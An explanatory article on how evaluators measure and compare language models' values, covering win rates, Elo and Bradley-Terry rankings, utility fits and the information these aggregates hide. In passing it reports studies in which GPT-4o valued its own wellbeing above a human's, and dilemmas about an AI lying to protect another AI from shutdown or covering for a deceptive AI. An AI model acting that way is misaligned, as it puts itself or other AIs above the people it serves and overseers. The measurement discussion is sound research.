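# What aggregate statistics hide when comparing AI models' values

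## Laying out the answers behind a value score

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, regularly face questions with no single correct answer, such as whether to report a student's troubles at home or how frank to be with someone who is grieving. Models answer these questions differently, so developers and outside researchers try to measure what each model favours and compare the results. They usually put hundreds or thousands of questions to each model and summarise the answers in a few numbers, such as a score for each value, a ranking of values, or a single correlation between two models. Models with the same numbers may still have given very different answers, so anyone judging a comparison has to start from the answers and trace how they were turned into the numbers.

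### What "a model's values" means

Evaluators of language models mostly claim less by "values" than people do in everyday speech. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) counts as a value any normative consideration that appears to influence a model's response to a subjective question. If a user complains about a job and the model suggests reshaping the role, the paper labels the reply "personal agency". The label is based on the reply alone and makes no claim about the model's inner workings. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological testing applied to these systems, similarly limits the term "construct". Psychologists use it for an abstract attribute such as extraversion, but when the review applies it to a language model, it refers only to systematic patterns of response.

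*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's values more strictly, as a latent and stable preference structure reflected in its judgments across diverse contexts. No single answer can establish that a model has such a structure.

These definitions share the idea of a disposition, a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, including conditions nobody has tried. Some philosophers hold that a desire is just a disposition. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's version, in which a person who desires something tends to act in ways that would help bring it about if the person's beliefs were correct. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) has a practical reason for using dispositions to choose: they allow preferences to be studied without first settling whether a model is conscious or feels pleasure.

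An evaluator records a pattern in a model's answers and can only infer a disposition from it. That inference can fail even when the pattern is perfectly regular. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave a 300-item personality inventory to 56 models. Five models returned the same number for every item, regardless of its content, so their answers were consistent but revealed nothing about personality.

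### The answer table

A value evaluation produces a table of raw data with a row for each model and a column for each item. An item is one question, dilemma or pair of options. Each cell holds several answers because evaluators give each model the same item more than once.

Evaluators repeat items because a language model normally picks its words partly at random, so one answer is one draw from a range of possible answers. A setting called temperature controls the degree of randomness. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 five times on a subjective task (choosing the emoji that fits a message) at the low temperature of 0.2. Over half of the queries produced inconsistent answers. Evaluators also reword the item or swap the order of its options, so a full cell holds a small table of answers.

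For *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote 100 "ladders", each consisting of seven versions of one outcome, ordered from least to most desirable. They paired every version with each of 30 fixed comparison statements and asked the model to choose 20 times per pair, ten times in each order of the options. That makes about 420,000 answers for one model. They set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness, so the ten repeats in one order should largely agree with each other. Comparing answers between the two orders is therefore probably more informative than comparing repeats within one order.

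Few readers of a published comparison see such a table. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) points out that every benchmark run generates these data and that evaluators routinely discard them once they have the aggregate score. The paper presents OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. The archive stores the original item separately from the input the model received, and it also records the model's configuration. Recording the exact input matters for value questions because a change of wording can change the answer.

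### Three formats for an item

On a rating scale, the model rates how well a statement describes it, say from 1 to 5. The inventory that Meyer and colleagues used includes the statement "I worry about things". A model that habitually gives high numbers will look anxious on this item, so the inventory also contains reversed items such as "I keep my cool", where a high number indicates calm. An anxious respondent rates the first statement high and the second low, while a habit of giving high numbers raises both ratings. Psychologists call such a habit a response bias.

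A forced-choice item offers two options and requires the model to pick one. The options may be outcomes, or simply the names of two values. The cell then contains a label and no indication of strength: a bare preference and an overwhelming one look the same, and a model with no preference must pick something anyway. (An expanded-choice format also admits "equal", "it depends" or no answer.)

The remaining common format is a scenario with two possible actions. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces 3,000 of these dilemmas. In one, an AI system that teaches creative writing finds a coded cry for help in a student's essay, although its instructions cover only technical grading. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 chose to report the concern to a human, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not. The paper counts reporting as a win for care over privacy.

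That last step is an interpretation, because the model picks an action and the evaluator then assigns a value to it. Chiu and colleagues had another language model assign values to each action from a list of 16 classes, and asked human annotators to check 150 dilemmas. The annotators rated the match between value and action 4.25 out of 5 on average. They judged whether the value supports the action, so their ratings don't show whether it influenced the model's choice. A model might, for example, leave the essay alone because its instructions said to grade technique.

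### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists have long distinguished between what people say they prefer and what their choices imply. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models. In the paper, a stated preference is a principle the model endorses when asked a general question, and a revealed preference is one an observer infers from the model's decisions in concrete situations.

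Stated preferences are easy to collect. Chiu and colleagues paired their 16 values in every order and put each pair into five question templates, such as "Which is more important to uphold", for a total of 1,200 questions. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asks for a number instead: of 100 situations of a certain kind, "in how many would you prioritize Value A over Value B?" A model's stated preferences can differ greatly from the preferences its choices reveal. When Chiu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about values directly, both models ranked privacy 14th out of 16, but their choices in the dilemmas put it first.

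Wang and colleagues say that a choice in an imagined dilemma is not a revealed preference, because nothing follows from it for the model. In their own experiments, 20 models chose between two tasks and then had to do, or at least begin, the one they had chosen. Chiu and colleagues use the term more widely, to include choices in imagined dilemmas, and so do Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) in *Mind the Gap*, which reuses the same dilemmas. The wider usage is common enough to keep, provided one remembers that "revealed" then means "inferred from answers about a concrete case" and not that anyone watched the model act.

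### From the table to a score

The mean hides how spread out the ratings are. A model that answers 3 every time and a model that alternates between 1 and 5 both average 3. The mean also hides which items received which ratings.

The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the model picks a given option or value. A good deal disappears in the counting. The procedure in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) is typical. It asks about each pair in several wordings, in both orders and several times over, adds all the choices into one count for each side, and drops any reply that a program cannot parse. Now suppose that a model always picks whichever option comes first. Each side comes first equally often, so each side wins half the time, and the count is exactly what a truly indifferent model would produce. The order of the options would have separated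 the two cases, but the count no longer contains it. (Elo ratings and utility models, which many studies use in place of win rates, start from the same kind of count.)

A correlation can compare two models' value profiles, which are lists with one score per value. The Pearson correlation, r, divides the covariance of the two lists by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the paired scores fit a straight line, but it doesn't depend on the level or spread of either list. For example, if five values have win rates of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 percent in one model, and 54, 52, 50, 48 and 46 percent in another, the correlation is 1, even though the first model has strong priorities and the second has hardly any.

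The Spearman correlation, ρ, is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it also discards the distances between scores. If the first model's win rates were instead 76, 75, 74, 13 and 12 percent, Pearson's r against the second model would fall to 0.88, because the points would no longer lie on a line. Spearman's ρ would stay at 1, because the order would be the same.

Studies often apply several of these steps in a row. Mahajan and colleagues measure revealed preferences by converting a model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas into Elo ratings for 16 values. They then rank the values from 1 to 16 and correlate these ranks with those from the model's stated preferences. The result is a single ρ, from which nobody could recover the model's choice in any one dilemma.

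### Equal scores without a shared answer

A constructed example shows how much information can be lost at the first step. Two models face the same 100 dilemmas between privacy and care, fifty set in hospitals and fifty in offices.

| | Privacy chosen, hospital dilemmas | Privacy chosen, office dilemmas | Privacy chosen, all dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
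| Model B | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 100 |

Both models have a 50 percent win rate for privacy and for care. On the numerical question from *Strangers to Themselves*, both could truthfully answer "50". If privacy and care were two of 16 values and the other 14 scores also matched, the two profiles would correlate perfectly. Yet the models disagree on every item, and a hospital that replaced one with the other would get the opposite conduct in every case.

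Comparing the answers item by item exposes the difference at once. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, faced the same problem with image recognition, where two systems can make equally many mistakes on entirely different pictures. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

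Kappa (κ) can be calculated with "privacy" and "care" in place of "correct" and "incorrect". Two unrelated models that each choose privacy half the time would agree on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 of the items. Models A and B agree on none, so κ = (0 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = −1, the lowest possible value. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) proves that kappa cannot be high between two systems with very different accuracies. The same arithmetic applies to two models that choose privacy at very different rates, so their kappa should be interpreted carefully.

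A model C that tosses a coin on every dilemma would also score about 50. Repeating each dilemma distinguishes it from the others, because its answers vary while model A's stay the same.

Real data show milder versions of the same cancellation. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) examines a published experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 pairings of a model and a benchmark, the median change in the overall score was 0.7 percentage points, while the median of the average change per item, ignoring direction, was 6.8 points. The ratio of about ten may not hold for values, because these were tests of ability and the 32 pairings share items and related models, but changes in opposite directions can cancel in any average.

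### Four kinds of claim

People draw both modest and ambitious conclusions from the same score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) explains that a score on a benchmark of predictive performance supports a conclusion only together with further assumptions, and that more ambitious conclusions need more of them. For the values of language models, it helps to distinguish four kinds of claim.

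A descriptive claim reports how a model answered a particular set of items, such as "model A chose privacy in 50 of these 100 dilemmas", and doesn't predict how the model would answer others. Supporting the claim requires an intact answer table and a record of the wording, the settings and the model version.

The claim that "Model A favours privacy more than model D does" is justified only if both models met the same items under the same conditions and the difference between them exceeds what repeated runs of a single model would produce. The difference must also concern privacy itself. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models on their personality inventory to response bias, which reflects how the models use a scale rather than their character. The corresponding figure for people is 9 to 16 percent.

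A dispositional claim is that the model has a stable tendency to favour privacy, including on items nobody has asked yet. To support it, the pattern has to hold across new dilemmas, new wordings and a change of format. Model A fails this test for the claim "tends to favour privacy", but may well pass it for "favours privacy in hospitals and care in offices". Readers can't see this narrower pattern from the win rate of 50 percent.

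The behavioural claim, that the disposition guides what the model does outside the test when it advises a user or carries out a task, is the most ambitious. Only observations of such conduct can support it. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models endorse thinking before acting when they answer a questionnaire, but then often recommend impulsive actions. Combining a study of answers with a study of conduct is not enough either. Reynolds argues that two well-supported inferences do not automatically form a chain, because the system, the conditions or the outcome may have changed between them. For example, one team may show that a model reliably picks privacy in written dilemmas, and another that a product built on that model rarely leaks personal data. Both may be right, but the low rate of leaks may be due to a filter that the second team never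 switched off.

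## Ranking a model's values from its choices

A value's win rate depends on which values it is compared with. If most of the dilemmas that involve privacy set it against creativity, and the model rarely chooses creativity, privacy will win most of its comparisons without being tested against values the model often chooses. Win rates in chess have the same problem, since no one plays every other player. Evaluators of language models have borrowed the solution used in chess. They give each value a rating and set the ratings so that the differences between them account for the results of the comparisons.

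### Elo ratings

The physicist Arpad Elo designed the rating system that chess federations use. In a value ranking the players are values and each dilemma is a match. If the model picks an action labelled "privacy" over an action labelled "care", privacy has won. Before the match, the current ratings R give privacy an expected score:

E(privacy) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(care) − R(privacy)) / 400))

Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or an expected score of about 0.91. After the match, the rating moves towards the result:

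new R(privacy) = R(privacy) + K × (S − E(privacy))

S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K determines how far a single match can move a rating (chess typically uses 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices). Suppose privacy and care both start at 1,000 and K is 32. A first win lifts privacy to 1,016 and drops care to 984, since care loses whatever privacy gains. A second win adds only 14.5 points, because privacy was already slightly more likely to win.

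This procedure gives recent matches more weight. That suits chess players, who improve and decline, but a fixed model does not change, and the order in which an evaluator processes the dilemmas is arbitrary. If privacy wins seven of ten dilemmas against care, it finishes 43 points ahead when the seven wins come first and 127 points ahead when the three losses come first, with the same starting ratings and the same K.

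Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, documented this problem for ratings of language models themselves. They simulated 1,000 matches between two models and reshuffled the same results into different orders. The ratings were stable when the better model won at least 60 percent of the time. When it won close to 50 percent, a single ordering could leave the weaker model ahead, and the ratings stabilized only after they averaged over 100 or more orderings. The problem persists where evaluators still update ratings after each match. For example, *When Elo Lies* (2026) reports that the order of submissions is one of several settings that can drastically change a model's Elo score in competitive programming.

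### Fitting all the choices at once

The remedy is older than Elo's system. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) recounts. In the Bradley-Terry model each value i has a strength β_i, and

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_i − β_j))

This is the curve of Elo's expected score in other units. Multiplying β by 400 / ln 10, about 174, turns it into Elo points. The difference lies in the fitting. The evaluator searches for the strengths that make the whole set of choices most probable, which means maximising

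log L = Σ w_ij × log P(i beats j)

where w_ij is the number of times i beat j and the sum runs over all ordered pairs. Only counts enter the formula, so the order of the matches cannot affect the result. Elo's update is one small step towards this maximum, taken on the evidence of a single match. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, replaced the update with such a maximum-likelihood fit and proved that the ranking it produces is stable. For the ten dilemmas above, the fit puts privacy 147 points ahead in every order.

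Many published "Elo ratings" are Bradley-Terry strengths expressed in Elo units. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers, computes its scores this way. *SciArena* (2025) adopted Chatbot Arena's method on the grounds that ordinary Elo ratings depend on the order in which votes are processed.

The Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, adds one refinement. An option has no fixed worth in it. Each time the option comes up, its utility is a fresh draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the respondent picks whichever option has the higher draw. Then

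P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Because every option has its own variance, the model can represent steady choices about one outcome and erratic choices about another. Two options whose means lie one unit apart give a win rate of 84 percent if each variance is 0.5, but only 69 percent if each variance is 2.

### What the fit assumes

All of these models place the options on a single scale, and an evaluator can check whether a language model's choices fit it. If privacy beats care 70 percent of the time and care beats creativity 70 percent of the time, the Bradley-Terry odds multiply (7/3 × 7/3), so privacy should beat creativity about 84 percent of the time. A language model that picks privacy over creativity in only 55 percent of cases doesn't fit the scale. Its choices may also form a cycle, with privacy beating care, care beating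 truthfulness and truthfulness beating privacy, each at 70 percent. The fit then assigns the three values equal strengths, so the ranking shows a tie even though the language model has a clear preference within each pair.

The ranking models also treat comparisons as independent, so ten variants of one dilemma count as ten pieces of evidence, even if the language model answers them all the same way for the same reason.

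Finally, the fit treats inconsistency as noise. Suppose a model chooses privacy over care in 70 of 100 dilemmas. The rating gap between the two values is 400 × log10(0.7 / 0.3), or about 147 points. One model might reach this figure by picking privacy with a probability of 0.7 in every dilemma. Another might reach it by always picking privacy in the 70 dilemmas set in hospitals and always picking care in the 30 set in offices. In a new hospital case, the first model will pick privacy about seven times in ten, but the second should pick it every time.

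Error bars do not distinguish the two models either. Researchers usually compute them by repeatedly resampling the dilemmas at random and refitting. For 70 wins in 100, this gives both models a range of roughly 78 to 230 points, because the method uses only the list of wins and losses. Repeated runs or separate results for each setting would show the difference. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), a study of everyday dilemmas from the discussion site Reddit, calculates how often each of four values beats the others, both overall and within each Reddit community.

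A fit always produces a ranking, even if its assumptions don't hold, so evaluators hold back some of the choices and test whether the fitted strengths predict them. In an exploratory project described on the forum LessWrong, a researcher named Tim fitted Bradley-Terry models to a public set of 43,960 questions that trade off 3,302 values. He fitted each model on 90 percent of the questions, predicted the winners in the remaining 10 percent, and repeated this with 50 random splits. The predictions were right 88.1 percent of the time for Grok-4 and 85.6 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 63.9 percent for GPT-4o and 62.4 percent for o4-mini. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Each value appears in only about 27 questions on average, so thin data may explain some of the errors, but it can't explain why predictions from the same questions are so much more accurate for Grok-4.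 The fit for o4-mini ranks all 3,302 values even though it mispredicts more than a third of new choices.

### LitmusValues

LitmusValues, a pipeline by Chiu and colleagues, applies Elo ratings to the dilemmas about AI systems described earlier. The team took its 16 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec, which set out how the developers want their models to behave. Claude 3.5 Sonnet expanded each of 1,040 short questions, such as whether to lie about another AI's intentions to keep it from being shut off, into ten dilemmas with a setting and a conflict. The team drew 3,000 of these dilemmas at random. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also assigned the value labels.

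The model under test receives only the dilemma and outputs "Action 1" or "Action 2". Each answer counts as a win for every value behind the chosen action, and the resulting Elo ratings determine the values' ranks.

The study covered more than 20 models, which newer generations have since overtaken. Every developer's flagship model ranked privacy first or second. Creativity, adaptability and learning generally came near the bottom. The ranking of care varied most visibly between models. It was in the top three for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, but 10th for GPT-4.1 and 11th for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Longer reasoning barely changed the order, and in most model families neither did model size.

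The ranking depended on who was affected. Chiu and colleagues recalculated the ratings separately for values that concerned humans and values that concerned other AI systems. Averaged over ten models, justice ranked 6.9 places higher when it concerned humans and privacy 5.9 places higher, while communication ranked 6.3 places lower. These are large differences in a ranking with only 16 places. Privacy's position in the pooled ranking therefore depends partly on how many of the 3,000 dilemmas are about people.

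Chiu and colleagues nevertheless describe the rankings as consistent, based on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. They measured how well a model's priorities agreed across the five most common settings, such as health care and education. Alpha was 0.762 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.692 for GPT-4o. These figures compare one ranking per setting, and each ranking pools many choices. A model could answer individual dilemmas erratically and still produce similar rankings in every setting, as long as its overall leanings were the same.

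Alpha was lower for stated preferences, at 0.550 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.629 for GPT-4o. Chiu and colleagues conclude that a model's choices are a more reliable guide to its values than its statements. But they obtained the figures for stated preferences by rewording a question, and the figures for choices by changing the setting of a dilemma. A fair comparison would require rewording the dilemmas as well.

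### Several values behind one action

Inferring which value won from the chosen action causes more trouble than the arithmetic. In one of the dilemmas, an AI system monitors another AI that may be deceiving people but also provides health care to vulnerable patients. Playing down the risks is labeled with care and protection, while reporting them accurately is labeled with protection, professionalism and truthfulness. If the model reports them accurately, truthfulness is counted as beating care, but so is professionalism, even if it had no bearing on the choice. Protection is counted as both winning and losing because it is a label on both actions.

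*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the dilemmas to rank the values of other models, notes that a single action in the dataset can carry several values. A value that often appears with truthfulness will rise and fall in the ranking with it, so its rank may be a poor measure of how much that value itself influences the model's choices. An evaluator can reduce this problem by treating each action's strength as the sum of its values' strengths and fitting these sums to the choices. This works only if the two values appear separately often enough to distinguish their effects.

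The prompt always presents doing something as Action 1 and not doing it as Action 2, so a general reluctance to act, or a habit of answering "Action 2", would raise the ranking of whichever values more often support inaction.

### What ranks leave out

The ratings that Chiu and colleagues publish for two of their models show how much goes missing in the ranks:

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
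|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 1168 (1st) | 1030 (2nd) |
| Care | 986 (11th) | 1017 (3rd) |
| Creativity | 853 (16th) | 994 (9th) |

In Claude 3.7 Sonnet, privacy is rated 315 points above creativity, which implies that it would win about 86 percent of direct contests between the two. In Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap is 36 points, which implies that privacy would win about 55 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's values are ranked from 1 to 16, like any other model's, but the ranks hide the fact that its ratings are nearly equal. Respect, rated 993, ranks directly below creativity, and a few different answers could reverse their order.

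In the Bradley-Terry rankings that Tim fitted, both GPT-4.1-mini and Grok-4 put "dramatic craft" above "narrative restraint", but the difference in strength is 1.73 for GPT-4.1-mini and 7.10 for Grok-4. By the Bradley-Terry formula, dramatic craft should win about 85 percent of contests against narrative restraint in GPT-4.1-mini and more than 99.9 percent in Grok-4.

### Utility Engineering

An evaluator can avoid value labels by rating outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) assembled 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid that devastates the Earth. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments they ran each prompt ten times. They also swapped the order of the options, combined the answers,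 and fitted a Thurstonian model to the resulting preferences.

Combining the two orders matters because some models chose the same letter whichever option came first. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders, but it chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference when it has to pick, and they record such cases as fifty-fifty. In support, they report that utilities fitted this way predict unseen choices much better than utilities fitted to one order alone. This is good evidence about the average case, but a model that failed to weigh the options would also give the same letter in both orders. Only an explicit option to call a tie could distinguish indifference from that failure.

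Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which applies the same method to 144 scenarios about education, put all 10,296 pairs to its model ten times each, at a cost of 102,960 queries. For 500 outcomes the same approach would take over a million queries per language model. Mazeika and colleagues instead choose the pairs as they go:

1. They draw a random set of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often, ask about these pairs and fit a first set of utilities.
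2. Among the pairs not yet asked, they look for those whose fitted means are close together and whose outcomes have had few comparisons so far.
3. They ask about a batch of these pairs, refit the utilities, and return to step 2.

For the same number of queries, this procedure predicts choices better than picking pairs at random, but it seldom compares outcomes whose utilities are far apart. It ranks those outcomes largely through chains of comparisons with outcomes in between, which assumes that all outcomes fit on one scale. If a model's choices between very different outcomes don't fit that scale, this sampling method is less likely to reveal it.

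### Does coherence grow with scale?

*Utility Engineering* is best known for its claim that larger language models have more coherent preferences, and that value systems have therefore emerged in them "in a meaningful sense". Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models, as measured by the general-knowledge test MMLU, chose more decisively and kept to their choice more often when the options changed places. The fitted utilities also predicted these models' held-out choices more accurately. Circular preferences became rarer too. In random sets of three outcomes, the probability of a cycle fell below 1 percent for the largest models, compared with 25 percent if each choice were random.

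The trend is clear, but the test is partly an easy one. Three outcomes drawn at random from a list that includes kayaks and asteroid impacts usually differ so much that almost any respondent who understands them will rank them without contradiction. Cycles are most likely among outcomes of nearly equal worth, and few random sets of three consist of such outcomes. Ajayi and colleagues look for subtler contradictions by using ladders, which vary one outcome in small steps.

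Rising accuracy also has more than one possible cause. No utility function can predict the choices of a small model that misreads the question and answers almost at random, so accuracy would rise as models understood the questions better, even if their priorities became no firmer. A model that had merely absorbed the common view that $500,000 is better than $10 would also choose predictably between such pairs.

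Mazeika and colleagues argue that the models are doing more than repeating their answers. They trained linear classifiers to predict the utilities from the models' internal activations, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models. They also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and checked whether the answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. For the largest models, it was in more than 60 percent of cases. The utilities therefore carry over to open questions to some extent, but a sizeable share of answers were options with a lower utility.

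High accuracy in predicting held-out choices is fairly common. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports more than 85 percent accuracy for all 28 of its fits, but it also describes a gap between the fitted utilities and what the models do.

### Exchange rates

The most widely quoted numbers in *Utility Engineering* are exchange rates between lives. To calculate them, Mazeika and colleagues include outcomes that differ in quantity, such as various numbers of lives saved in a given country. For each good X they fit a curve to the utilities of N units:

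U_X(N) = a_X × ln(N) + b_X

They then look for the quantities of two goods that the model values equally. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The same model may deny preferring people from one country to people from another when asked directly.

The ratios look more exact than they are because they depend exponentially on differences in utility. If two goods have the same slope a, the exchange rate between them is e^((b_1 − b_2)/a). With a slope of 0.5, for example, a utility difference of 1.15 gives a ratio of 10 to 1, and an error of 0.35 in that difference would double or halve the ratio. Mazeika and colleagues leave out goods whose curve fits badly, but a good fit doesn't rule out errors that affect every point on the curve, such as a reaction to a country's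 name regardless of the number beside it. "GPT-4o would trade ten lives for one" therefore summarizes a calculation from many separate choices. Those choices support the claim that, in this format, GPT-4o tended to choose outcomes that saved lives in Japan even when the alternative saved somewhat more in the United States.

### Comparing ratings across models

Each rating measures a value relative to the same model's other values. In the table above, privacy has a rating of 1168 in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1030 in Gemini 2.5 Pro, but this doesn't show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet values privacy more. In both models the 16 ratings average about 1,000, so one value can rise only if others fall.

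Psychologists call such scores ipsative and have long argued over them because personnel tests often use forced choices. Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (2020), in *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?*, explain that each person's scores add up to the same total, which makes comparisons between people impossible. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, similarly warn that counting how often a language model selects each option does not support valid comparisons between models.

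Suppose models could be scored from 0 to 10 on how much inconvenience to their users they would accept to protect a value. One model scores 6 for privacy and 3 for care, and another scores 8 for privacy and 9 for care. In dilemmas between the two values, the first model picks privacy and the second picks care. Privacy therefore ranks above care only for the first model, even though the second would accept more inconvenience to protect privacy.

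The same dependence can mislead a developer comparing two versions of a model. If further training makes the new version put more weight on truthfulness, it will choose truthfulness in some conflicts where the old version chose privacy. Privacy's rating will then drop, even though the model treats privacy the same way except when it conflicts with truthfulness.

Ipsative scores also distort correlations. *The Motivational Value Systems Questionnaire (MVSQ)*, which describes a forced-choice test of human values, gives the average correlation among k such scores as −1/(k − 1). This is −0.33 for four values and about −0.07 for sixteen, whatever the answers. The scores' covariances with any outside measure must also sum to zero, so if some values correlate positively with scores on a safety test, others must correlate negatively. A negative correlation for care, for example, may be partly a by-product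 of positive ones for privacy and respect.

Neither Elo nor Bradley-Terry scores can show the overall level of a model's values, because adding 100 points to every value leaves each predicted choice unchanged. Okada and colleagues use a Thurstonian model that estimates traits for many respondents together and is meant to put them on a common scale. In simulations, however, Schulte and colleagues found that its scores stay partly ipsative, or relative to the respondent's other traits, when every choice counts in favour of the trait behind the chosen option. This happened even in questionnaires that measure 30 traits. Value dilemmas normally have this form, since picking an action counts for its values and never against them.

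### Claims a ranking supports

Differences between a model's ratings are more reliable to compare than the ratings themselves, because the arbitrary level cancels out. Both models in the table faced the same 3,000 dilemmas, so an evaluator can say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet favoured actions labelled "privacy" over actions labelled "creativity" by a wider margin than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Such comparisons are doubtful for labels that often occur together, such as professionalism and truthfulness.

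A ranking of a single model's values can show which of the listed values tended to win in the dilemmas used. If privacy comes first, it is first among these 16 values. Where the ratings are close, the order needs error bars. Chatbot Arena accounts for overlapping confidence intervals when it ranks language models, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes. A ranking of values can do the same by giving creativity and respect the same rank for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

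If the ratings also predict choices that the evaluator left out when fitting them, they can support a forecast of which value the model will usually favor in new dilemmas of the same kind, and roughly how often. The forecast is an average over the mixture of cases in the test, so a hospital that wants to know whether a model will disclose a particular patient's record needs the model's answers to cases like that one.

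## Checking the single answers behind a ranking

An answer about one patient's record is useful to a hospital only if the model would give it again. Evaluators can check this by repeating the question with one thing changed. Some changes, such as swapping the order of the two options, should make no difference. Others should shift the answer in a known direction, and a few, such as moving the question into another task, may change it for good reason.

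### Repeating the item

Suppose a model picks privacy in 18 of 20 repeats of one dilemma. Of the 190 possible pairs of answers, 154 match, an agreement of 81 percent. Averaging this agreement over all dilemmas and correcting for chance, as in Cohen's kappa, gives an agreement coefficient for the whole test. If the coefficient is low, a single answer predicts the next one poorly. The model may still have a preference, since picking privacy in 14 of 20 repeats can reflect a steady 70 percent chance of choosing it.

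High agreement between repeated answers is weak evidence of a real preference, because at a temperature of zero almost any model repeats itself, including one that always picks the first option. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) needs no repeats, because it reads the probability of each answer directly from the model's underlying scores. It still finds that the preferences change with how the options are presented, which repeating the same prompt could not reveal.

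### Swapping the options

The flip rate is the share of items for which the model's choice changes when the options swap places. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests, compares the content of the chosen options rather than their letters. A model that answers "A" in both orders has therefore flipped, because "A" stood for a different option each time.

The flip rate limits how far a swap can move a score. If 20 percent of the dilemmas flip, privacy's win rate can differ by at most 20 percentage points between the two orders. But the difference can also be zero, because flips in opposite directions can cancel out, so an evaluator who compares only the two win rates may miss every flip.

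As with GPT-4o's repeated "A", a flip may reflect either indifference or a habit of picking one position or letter. The habit matters most in comparisons between models. *GYROval* (2026) points out that if the option of interest always has the same label, each model's preference for that label adds a constant to its score that differs from model to model. Neither telling the model that the options are in random order nor asking it to reason first removes the bias. Asking in every order removes it from the average, and *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) calls this standard practice. But the evaluator still doesn't know which option the model favours on an item where its answer flips.

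Swapping the order of the answers is not enough for yes-or-no questions, because a model may also favour the word "yes". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates the model's stance on the moral question from the effects of position, word and verdict.

### Rewording the item

A new wording can affect answers in two ways. It may push all of them in one direction, which changes the win rate. It may also push some dilemmas towards privacy and others away from it, which changes many answers and leaves the win rate alone. Splitting up the variance distinguishes the two cases:

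variance of one answer = item + wording + item × wording + repeat

The third term, the interaction, is large when the effect of a wording depends on the dilemma. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses a decomposition of this kind and explains which parts shrink when an evaluator collects more data. For a score that averages over I items, W wordings and R repeats,

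variance of the score = V_item / I + V_wording / W + V_interaction / (I × W) + V_repeat / (I × W × R)

Suppose items account for 50 percent of the variance of single answers, wording for 5, the interaction between items and wording for 25, and repeats for 20. With 100 items, one wording and 20 repeats, the variance of the average score is 5.8 percent of a single answer's, and almost nine tenths of it comes from the wording. Using five wordings with four repeats each takes the same 2,000 answers but reduces the variance to 1.6 percent. Adding more repeats of the one wording would have barely reduced it. The interaction adds little to the variance of either score, even though it accounts for a quarter of the variance of single answers.

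Stable scores are weak evidence of stable answers, because changes in the answers behind a value's score can cancel out. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) tried five wordings of each task and divided the standard deviation of each value's score by its mean. The result was 9.3 percent for a questionnaire about values and 2.5 percent for decisions in concrete scenarios, and the paper concludes that such decisions are highly stable across prompts. The comparison between the formats is useful, but the calculation uses one score per value, so it cannot detect changes that cancel out.

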